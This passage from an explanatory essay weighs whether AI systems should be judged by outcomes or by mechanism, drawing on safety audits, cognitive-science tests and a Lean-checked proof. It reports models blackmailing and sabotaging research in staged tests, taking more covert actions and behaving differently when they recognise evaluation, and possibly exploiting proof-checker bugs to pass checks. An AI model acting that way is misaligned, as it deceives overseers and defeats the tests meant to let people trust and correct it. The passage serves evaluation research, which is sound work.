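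The audit's evidence about reasons is less clear. The advice data differed from the test-like data in both situations and reasoning, and the largest test-like dataset seems to have included ethical reasoning too. The unfamiliar situations may therefore have contributed as much as the reasons to the benefit outside the test. In all these datasets, "reasoning" means the explanation a user would see. Training on such explanations changed the models' behaviour, but this does not show that the models acted for the reasons they gave.

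Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. The researchers suspect that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

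### When a model recognises a test

A model may represent, in words or only internally, that it is being tested. This is called evaluation recognition, and it can make a safety test a poor guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Similarly, a speed camera measures cars accurately, but drivers who notice it slow down, so its readings may be a poor guide to their speed on the rest of the road.

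*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects rates published by Anthropic. A method that translates a model's internal activity into text found signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations, which suggests that the method doesn't simply report recognition everywhere. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that internal recognition is much more common than stated recognition. That may be right, but the figures come from different tests, so the gap between 9% and 26% doesn't cleanly measure how much recognition goes unstated.

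Experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research suggest that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour had also made the models more aware of being tested, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness.

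The size of the distortion depends on how often recognition occurs. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test cases, misbehaves at rate *a* in those and at rate *b* in the others, then

measured rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it recognises 16% of test cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.4%, which is close to the 10% rate in ordinary use. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 1%. This assumes that the model behaves the same in unrecognised tests as in ordinary use, and that researchers can reliably detect when it recognises a test.

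Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two imaginary models. One always behaves well in settings that look like tests and never in settings that look like ordinary use. The other behaves well half the time in both. If half the cases come from each setting, both models average 50%, however many cases there are. To tell the models apart, an evaluator has to present the same tasks in both settings and compare the rates of good behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between these rates the evaluation differential.

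Some safety claims hold up better than others when a model behaves very differently in tests and in ordinary use. If a model commits blackmail in a test, we know that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that it misbehaves in fewer than 10% of ordinary cases is much less reliable. In one invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases but 25% of ordinary ones, so it passes a test with a 10% limit but exceeds that limit in ordinary use.

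### Dangers that nobody asked about

A model can also do harm by leaving something out. People often miss things when they focus on a narrow task. When psychologists asked people to count basketball passes in a video, about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In a later experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) investigated whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI models.

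Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest. Asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it much less often:

| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
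| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone. In a second experiment, Shin added a star to chest images and had models count the ribs. They failed to mention the star in 46 to 100% of cases, a range that includes the human rates in both gorilla experiments.

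The rates are similar, but the causes are probably different. Psychologists usually explain the human failure by limited attention, which the main task uses up. Shin thinks the models fail because a narrow request limits what they include in their answers. In a further experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With no question about it, the models always reported the danger, and with one they almost never did. If they had been running out of attention, more questions should not have helped. But as the questions increased from one to three, Claude Haiku's reporting rate rose from 0 to 88% and its answers became longer. The OpenAI models' rates stayed at zero, which fits either explanation.

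Shin measured what the models reported, and a model may represent a danger without mentioning it. This is an important difference from the gorilla experiments. Shin rightly replies that people in those experiments also miss things because of the task they are given. But people who never noticed the gorilla could not have reported it if asked, whereas the models readily reported the danger when the request was broader.

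The cause of a missed danger affects which remedies help. Giving a radiologist more time or fewer tasks may help if attention is the bottleneck. Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5, which omitted the danger in every usable response to the narrow requests, though only nine responses for the ordinary work-up were usable. Adding a second model to look for anything important the first had left out did help. It caught all 24 dangers that GPT-4o mini had omitted, and raised false alarms in 3 of 24 scenarios without a second danger. Some remedies may work for both radiologists and models, since radiologists also find more when someone tells them what to look for.

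The study has a single author, AI judges scored the responses, and several of the models are old. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newest, reported the danger in 96% of 24 scenarios even when the instructions forbade it, so the omission is not inevitable in language models.

### The case for testing behaviour

A patient whose collapsed lung goes unreported suffers the same harm whether the cause was limited attention or a narrow request. The harm comes from conduct, which evaluators can observe much more directly than reasons. Requiring proof of moral competence before trusting any system would also set a standard we rarely apply to people. Employers usually rely on a candidate's record and references without knowing why the candidate has been honest.

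Behavioural tests also exposed most of the problems described here. In these three cases, the solution to a misleading test was a broader or better-designed one. Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader behavioural audit and discovered that their first remedy was too narrow. Haas and colleagues propose testing competence by changing the questions and examining the answers. Shin found the omissions by giving the same model the same scenario with two different requests.

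Broad safety tests do seem to predict some results on other tests. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the safest and least safe models remained so when the prompts and scorers changed. In the constitution experiments, models that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also tended to blackmail less often. But no published study appears to check directly how well safety scores predict a model's conduct in ordinary use.

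If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million similar cases, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures. The calculation also applies only if the test cases are a fair sample of those the model will encounter in use. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the staged tests of blackmail and sabotage, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety in other situations. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers still sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

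Developers can make a test more informative by keeping it out of training. Kutasov and colleagues chose blackmail scenarios partly because these were unlike Claude's training, so a low blackmail rate would suggest that good behaviour had carried over to new situations. Once a model trains on similar scenarios, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a low rate may mean only that it has learned how to behave in those scenarios.

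## When a different mechanism matters and when it does not

Knowing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test changes how much we can infer from its low blackmail rate. But a shopkeeper doesn't need to know that a calculator adds in binary. Researchers disagree about how often an AI system's mechanism matters.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism". This is the habit of treating any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's strategy lacks generality, even when the model scores at least as well as people. They think competence depends on how general and flexible a computation is, so they count a binary adder as competent at addition but not a table of memorised sums.

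Their main real-world example is the dispute over whether language models have syntactic competence. They cite evidence of hierarchical sentence structure inside the models to counter the linguists in Chomsky's tradition who deny that models have this competence. If "competence" means having the architecture that linguists attribute to humans, models lack it by definition, and no experiment could settle the dispute.

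The charge of chauvinism is fair against anyone who argues that a model can't really do something because it does it differently from people. It doesn't apply to a linguist who wants to know how people produce sentences, because a model that works differently is the wrong model for that purpose, however general it is. An unfamiliar mechanism is also a good reason for more testing. People have added numbers of every length by carrying, while a method nobody has examined has no such record. The lack of a record leaves open how general the method is, but it isn't evidence against its generality.

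Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a place to start looking, but not as a standard that every other system has to meet. Some would object that it is the only sensible standard, since humans are the one undisputed case of thinking with language, and the models learned from human text.

### Seven proposed fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, take nearly the opposite view. They divide human judgement into seven stages, pair each with a stage of processing in a language model, and find a "fault line" at every one:

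| Fault line | What people use, on this account | What language models have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social experience | Text |
| Parsing | An understanding of the situation | Text cut into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | No goals of their own |
| Causality | Causal models | Correlations |
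| Metacognition | Awareness of uncertainty and error | No such awareness |
| Value | Personal values and real stakes | Predictions of the next word |

Some of these differences follow from how engineers build the systems. A text-only model starts from text, which software cuts into tokens. This step is closer to what the ear does with sound than to understanding a situation. If a model does anything like understanding a situation, it does so in later layers, so the parsing comparison is uneven. The grounding difference has also narrowed, because newer models accept images, audio and video. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge this but call the access "derivative" because the models don't explore the world with a body. That may be true of most models, but we can't infer from it which of their judgements suffer.

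The causality claim has some experimental support. Models did substantially worse when researchers asked about unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships, which suggests that they relied partly on familiar associations. This result doesn't show that language models in general cannot represent causes. The experience claim rests on failures at intuitive physics and at tracking beliefs, and the evidence on belief tracking is mixed.

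Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models lack metacognition "entirely", and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words don't reflect an internal confidence signal. This is mostly an assumption, because they present no measurements of internal activity. The claim also doesn't follow from the fact that a model always has to produce some output, because the output can be "I don't know". One could test the claim by checking whether a model expresses doubt more often about questions it gets wrong. If it does, something in the model carries information about its reliability.

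They also assert that training on human feedback makes a model act as if it had preferences without creating anything like them inside it. To show how odd the results can be, they cite responses that a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but that torturing a woman for the same purpose is acceptable. Such answers suggest incoherent values, but they don't rule out that something inside the model functions as a goal. The last fault line, value, is partly about accountability. A deployed model doesn't lose its job or reputation when it is wrong, but we can infer little from that about how it reaches a judgement.

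Several of these claims rest on a more general argument. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, picking one, and repeating. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk through a network of words, and conclude that the model forms no beliefs. The description is accurate, but it doesn't cover how the model computes the probabilities. One model might work out 47 + 38 by carrying and another might look up the sum, but both could give "85" a probability of 0.99 and so take the same random walk.

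Models and people seem to judge news outlets differently, even when they reach the same verdict. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models, all now old, the homepages of 2,302 outlets. The models agreed with NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sources, on 85 to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable. NewsGuard's criteria include editorial standards and correction policies, which a homepage may not reveal, so the models probably reached many of the same verdicts in another way, perhaps from the style of the headlines or from what they had learned about the outlets in training.

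That route is harder to identify. Loru and colleagues asked the models for keywords explaining each rating, and the models gave terms such as "sensationalism" and "neutral tone". But the keywords are also outputs, and may not reflect what produced the ratings. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes a comparison of six models with 50 people. The difference he describes is also in stated reasons. People justified their ratings with facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications followed patterns of language.

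Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry most that fluent answers will lead people to stop evaluating claims for themselves, a condition they call "Epistemia". This could happen even if the answers were accurate. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the seven fault lines, because people can also accept a human expert's answer without evaluating it.

### Intelligence as process

Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence consists in a process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished painting or proof is only a trace of it. They list seven features of this process: trial and revision, returning to a problem over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, deciding which problems are worthwhile, answering to other people, and being changed by the work.

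The process need not be human, so this is not mechanistic chauvinism. When a swarm of honeybees looks for a nest, scouts advertise different sites and send stop signals to scouts promoting rival ones. The swarm commits to a site only as evidence for it builds up. Richardson and colleagues count this as the same cycle of trial and revision. They also credit some AI agents with parts of it, but think no current kind of agent truly frames its own problem. Coding agents, for example, change their plans when a test fails but don't rethink what the task is.

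Their definition may be a good account of intelligence, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is right. The process matters when its purpose is to change the person doing the work. In an experiment they describe, secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more math practice problems. After losing the tool, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Two identical sheets of correct homework can therefore differ greatly in value to a teacher, though either would do for someone who only needed the answers.

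### Results that a computer can check

If someone says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, we can multiply the two numbers to check. It makes no difference whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer search or a lucky guess.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a much larger example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer do this checking.

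A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement answers four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena:

1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
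2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

None of these questions concerns how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The same 17 million lines would prove the same theorem if a random typist had produced them. The proof is self-certifying because anyone can confirm that it is correct by checking the outcome alone.

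A proof written by a human also needs such a check. On the day Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

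But a check certifies only what it covers. Buzzard, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

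The checker also has to be sound. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that during 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. If one did, its mechanism would matter a lot, because the agent would pass the check without proving anything. This is one reason to use several independent checkers.

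Finally, a correct proof may leave people without an explanation. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files were checked successfully. A 265-page draft on the same page aims to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical terms, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. The proof also doesn't guarantee that Claude's next unchecked mathematical claim will be correct.

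### Human-like, general and understandable

People who want a system to "work like a human" may actually want it to handle new cases, or to work in a way they can understand. A mechanism can be human-like, general or understandable without being either of the others.

Suppose a wine taster can recognise only wines from one valley and can't say how. An exact computer copy of the taster's brain would have a human-like mechanism, but its skill wouldn't be general, and nobody could follow the activity of its billions of neurons. Anyone can understand the table of 10,000 sums, but it isn't general either, and people don't add that way.

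A mechanism can be general without being human-like or understandable, as in small transformers that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on one such network. It learned a procedure that works for every pair of numbers on its clock, although its memorised answers interfered with the new procedure for a while. Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and combines them using sines and cosines. The procedure was already general before anyone understood it, and their analysis made it understandable without changing the network.

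### What different uses require

When nobody can check the outcomes one by one, the mechanism matters because it affects where the errors fall. Suppose two systems each rate 1,000 reliable news outlets, 100 of them right-leaning, and each wrongly calls 100 outlets unreliable. One makes mistakes equally often in every group, so it misjudges 10 right-leaning outlets. The other marks outlets down for using certain political words and misjudges 60. Both score 90%. Someone who checked every rating could correct either system's errors, but someone who relied on the second system's score would treat right-leaning outlets unfairly without knowing it. Loru and colleagues found that all three models misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets more often than others. An evaluator can find such a pattern by comparing groups, but must first think of the right groups, which is easier when they know what the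 system responds to.

**Cases beyond the tests.** To work on cases it wasn't tested on, a system needs a general mechanism, but not necessarily a human-like one. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones and the unintended rules in ConceptARC are problems because they cause errors on new cases. A rule that no person would think of would be fine for this purpose if it worked on every case.

**People who have to predict or correct the system** need a mechanism they can understand, sometimes even if it is less accurate. Suppose a pharmacist supervises a program that sets drug doses for 1,000 patients and can check only 100 of them. A simple program ignores kidney function and gets 50 doses wrong, all among the 100 patients with kidney disease. The pharmacist knows this, checks those patients and corrects every error. A more accurate program gets only 20 doses wrong, but nobody can predict which.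 Checking 100 patients at random would catch about two errors and leave 18. If nobody checked the doses, the more accurate program would be the better choice.

**Systems that stand in for human subjects.** This use most clearly requires a human-like mechanism, though how closely it must match depends on the question. A company predicting how shoppers will react to a price rise needs a model that responds to prices as they do, while a psychologist studying how shoppers decide needs one that also decides in the same way. Richardson and colleagues report that Centaur stops matching people after slight changes in wording that alter how people understand a task but not how the model treats it. An experimenter using Centaur to study the effect of wording would therefore get the wrong answer, even though the model predicts choices well in many other experiments.

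### Trusting people without knowing how they think

Tests of people, like the exam of two-digit sums for ten-year-olds, depend on what we know about how human abilities go together. In an earlier version of *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf see no prior reason to think that such knowledge also applies to language models. So it may be fair to ask more of a machine than of doctors and drivers, whom we trust without knowing how their brains work.

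A driving test covers only a few situations. The examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a picture of a child on the back of a bus, because practically every adult can. A driving program might complete the same route without that ability, so we would learn less from its pass than from a person's.

In the Scientific American article, Quattrociocchi imagines finding out that a doctor has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. Most patients would be alarmed. The discovery would remove a reason to expect good judgement in untested situations, though it wouldn't show that any of the doctor's diagnoses were wrong. A hospital could still trust such a doctor, but only after much broader testing than usual.

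People can build up similar knowledge about machines. We trust calculators, which don't add as we do, because engineers understand them and decades of use have shown how they fail. This knowledge is harder to build up for language models, partly because companies replace them so quickly. A driving examiner can rely on facts about human vision that were also true of the previous generation of drivers, but a hospital that has spent a year learning which mistakes one model makes may have to start again when the next model arrives.

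## Behavioural measures of process

Outsiders often can't examine a model's internal activity, but they can learn more from its behaviour than its total score shows. They can see how its answers change when a problem changes, which questions it gets wrong, how long it spends on each question, and what it does before answering. Any of these process measures can be evidence against a proposed mechanism, though different mechanisms may still produce the same pattern.

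### Changing what an explanation depends on

A controlled variation changes something that matters under one explanation but not under its rival, and keeps everything else fixed. Pfungst did this by putting blinders on Clever Hans, and Mitchell and Lewis did it by altering the alphabet in letter-string analogies. The same method can test how a system combines several pieces of information.

For example, people are more likely to pay extra for fancy jam in a farm shop than in a convenience store. One theory is that the farm shop makes jam seem like a treat, so people give more weight to quality and less to price. They buy the fancy jam if

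*a* × extra quality > *b* × extra price

where *a* and *b* are the weights. A rival explanation is that the farm shop leaves the weights alone and makes fancy jam more attractive by a fixed amount. Suppose the fancy jam is 3 points better than the ordinary one. A shopper buys it if the total below is above zero:

| Setting | Fancy jam costs $2 more | Fancy jam costs $4 more |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience store (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
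| Farm shop changes the weights (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Farm shop adds a fixed 2 points | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 8 + 2 = −3 |

If the fancy jam costs $2 more, both explanations predict that the shopper buys it in the farm shop but not in the convenience store. If it costs $4 more, only the first explanation predicts a sale.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 language models. They varied the price and quality of the better product, and added a sentence that presented each purchase as a treat or a practical matter. Every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, on average more than twice as often. Anyone who measured only the choices would have concluded that context affects the models as it affects people.

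The weights did not change in the same way. For ten of the models, the researchers could measure sensitivity to price and quality in five kinds of context, giving 50 combinations. In 26% of these, the model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people. In 12%, both changes went the opposite way, and in 62%, only one went the predicted way. If each change were equally likely to go either way, independently of the other, both would go the predicted way in 25% of combinations. Overall, 57 of the 100 changes went the predicted way, slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

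These results make it unlikely that the models generally shift their choices by reweighting price and quality. They don't show what the models do instead, because a variation can only rule out explanations that make a prediction about it. In addition, the claim that people reweight price and quality in this way comes from a theory and earlier experiments. If it is wrong, not reweighting them wouldn't make the models different from people.

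### Missing the same questions

If two systems solve problems in the same way, they should tend to fail on the same ones. Two systems with high scores will often agree simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed such a measure, called error consistency, in 2020. It is a form of kappa, the statistic that researchers use to compare essay graders, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

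κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),  where *c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong, *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two systems' accuracies.

Suppose a person and a machine each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 64 questions and both to be wrong on 4, so they agree on 68. If 12 of their 20 errors are on the same questions, they agree on 84, and error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they miss entirely different questions, they agree on only 60, and error consistency is −0.25.

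If two systems fail on the same questions only about as often as chance would predict, that is evidence against a shared strategy, provided each system fails on roughly the same questions when it repeats the test. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of the time made errors very similar to one another's, but that their errors matched people's little more than chance would predict.

A recent study of language models found much more overlap. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short puzzles to 120 people and eight models. Each puzzle describes the start and end of a story and offers two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a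 performance. (The answer key says the phone.)

People got 82.5% right on the puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% on those it missed. Arthur does not calculate error consistency, but from the reported figures we can estimate it at about 0.24 between R1 and an individual participant. The variation in human accuracy from puzzle to puzzle implies a value of about 0.22 between two participants. By this rough estimate, R1 shares a person's errors about as much as another person does.

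That is a much closer match than equal accuracy, but it may partly reflect the puzzles. People were split almost evenly on the ones R1 missed, which suggests that some of these have two reasonable answers. For example, Alec might well have jumped up in front of everyone. Any solver, however it worked, would often disagree with the answer key on such puzzles. Errors that only one strategy would produce, such as those from always picking the longer explanation, are better evidence about a mechanism than errors on questions that nearly everyone finds hard.

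Error consistency also becomes less reliable as scores rise. If two systems each miss 10 of 1,000 questions and share 5 of those errors, error consistency is again about 0.5, but that value depends on just five questions.

### Taking longer over harder problems

Psychologists have long used response times to study mental processes, because a strategy with more steps should usually take longer. A similar measure for language models that write out their reasoning is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces on problems that took people longer, within and across seven kinds of task.

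Arthur repeated the comparison with the story puzzles. People took longer on puzzles with more words, so the correlations below exclude the effect of length:

| Model | Correlation between trace length and human response time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

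A single trace is a noisy measure of how much work a puzzle takes. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with some randomness in its replies, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur also asked DeepSeek V3, which had no special training in reasoning, to think step by step. Its correlation was the lowest, but the difference between it and R1 could easily have been chance. The correlation may therefore not come from training in reasoning.

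The correlation could also arise from difficulty alone. Suppose a person multiplies on paper, while a machine multiplies by adding the first number again and again. These are the steps each takes:

| Problem | Person: products of single digits | Machine: additions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 × 34 | 4 | 34 |
| 12 × 345 | 6 | 345 |
| 12 × 876 | 6 | 876 |

The person and the machine use different methods, but both do more work as the numbers get longer over the first three problems. The last two problems distinguish the methods, because the person's number of steps stays at six while the machine's more than doubles. Researchers therefore need problems on which the proposed methods require different amounts of work if they want to learn about a mechanism from effort.

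Arthur chose story puzzles to exclude a particular shortcut. In formal logic, a model might have learned which forms of argument are hard and write more when one appears, without needing the extra steps. The story puzzles have no such forms. This is a sensible precaution, but the study controls for puzzle length but not difficulty, and a puzzle with two nearly equally good explanations will still slow down almost any solver that compares them.

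Several researchers criticised de Varda and colleagues for inferring too much about shared algorithms from a correlation. Arthur replies that the correlation is an observation to explain, not a claim about mechanism, and suggests that people and models may face similar constraints. Even read that way, the correlation is evidence against a mechanism that does the same amount of work on every problem, such as a plain look-up table. But McDermott's version of Block's conversation machine stores a delay with each reply, so a table could reproduce human response times if its builders stored them.

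### The Process Turing Test

The measures so far each use one kind of evidence. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) combined many kinds in what it calls a Process Turing Test, which tested whether a computer could tell people from AI agents by how they did 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology.

The researchers recruited 100 people and kept the data from 97. They also ran each of three agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) through all the tasks 50 times. People and agents used the same web pages, though the agents saw them as screenshots. Each task had one outcome, such as accuracy or points won, and several process features from earlier research.

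In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose among four decks of cards, two of which are safer. Suppose two players each choose a safe deck in six of ten rounds. One stays with a deck after winning and leaves it after losing, while the other switches every round whatever the result. They score the same on how often they choose safe decks, but process features, which include how often a player stays after a win and switches after a loss, can distinguish them.

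On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' outcomes did not differ significantly from people's. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to separate people from agents, and measured its success by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen agent run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two people score 0.9 and 0.4 and two agents score 0.6 and 0.1, the person has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. These were the averages:

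| Tasks | AUC from outcomes | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matched outcomes | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with different outcomes | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The first row shows that people and agents can get similar results while behaving differently. One matched task was a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. People and agents picked the right images about equally often but clicked on them in different patterns.

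But the contrast between 0.55 and 0.88 exaggerates the general advantage of process features. The researchers grouped those 13 tasks together because their outcomes were similar, so a classifier that used only outcomes was bound to do badly on them. Across all 30 tasks, outcomes gave an average AUC of 0.77, compared with about 0.87 for process features. The classifier also had several process features on most tasks, but only one outcome.

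Some of these features are outcomes measured in more detail. In a task about rotated shapes, for instance, they include accuracy on shapes turned by a large angle. Such features are informative, but they record which answers were right, not the steps that led to them.

Other differences between people and agents may come from the test conditions. In one task, players turn over tiles to judge which of two rows has the higher numbers, and the number of tiles they turn over is one process feature. People were told that each tile turned over loses points, but the printed prompt for agents did not mention this penalty. Unless the agents saw the penalty on the screen, they had less reason to stop early. A person given the agents' instructions might also have turned over more tiles.

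The classifiers were trained and tested on runs from the same three agents. Their success shows that those agents behave differently from this group of people under these conditions, but it doesn't show which difference in mechanism is responsible. A newer agent might differ from people in other ways or hardly at all.

Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably benefits if such tests work, which is a reason for independent replication. However, the team also reports results that are awkward for anyone selling a fixed test of humanness.

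### Centaur as a hard case

Unlike the three agents, Centaur was specially trained to behave like research participants, so its resemblance to people is a more demanding test of process measures. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1, using choices by over 60,000 people (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*).

The test of Centaur used data from people left out of its training. For each choice, Centaur assigned a probability to the option the person chose, and the error was the negative logarithm of that probability. Its average error was 0.44, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 0.64. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks averaged 0.56, equivalent to a probability of about 0.57. Centaur did better than those models in all but one of the experiments compared.

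Centaur also predicted people's choices well when the experiments changed in several ways. In one task, people make two choices in a row to find treasure. Centaur had trained on a version with spaceships, and it still predicted choices well when the story involved magic carpets. It also did well on a "bandit" task, in which people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. This task had three options, while those in its training data had either two or more than three. Centaur therefore learned more than the answers to a fixed set of questions.

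It is less clear whether Centaur learned how people do the tasks. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of its advantage over psychologists' models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. If people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, with no information about the task. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without a task description, but did worse than those models on other tasks when its input left out earlier choices.

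Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this further on the four tasks where Centaur predicts people best:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the psychologists' models |
|---|---|
| The record of events, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with an instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys that the person had pressed | 2 of 4 |

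Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. Removing the instructions still leaves the record of what happened. In a gardening task, this includes the features of each tree, the key the person pressed and the points that followed, so a careful reader could work out much of the task. In the second condition, the record can also show the person pressing other keys, so someone trying to predict that person would be right to disregard the instruction.

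The third row is stronger evidence because a list of key presses contains nothing about trees or points. A model that predicts well from this list must be using regularities in the sequence of choices. Those regularities are real features of human behaviour, but a model can use them without doing the task. Centaur still predicted significantly better with the full text on all four tasks, so it was not relying on key presses alone. Liu and Ding add that their result does not invalidate the general approach of training models on human data.

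The original paper partly answers the objection about earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play games by itself, continuing from its own choices instead of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In the treasure task, its runs showed the same mix of two learning strategies as people's. Centaur had no human choices to continue in these runs, so it must have learned at least some patterns that it can produce without them.

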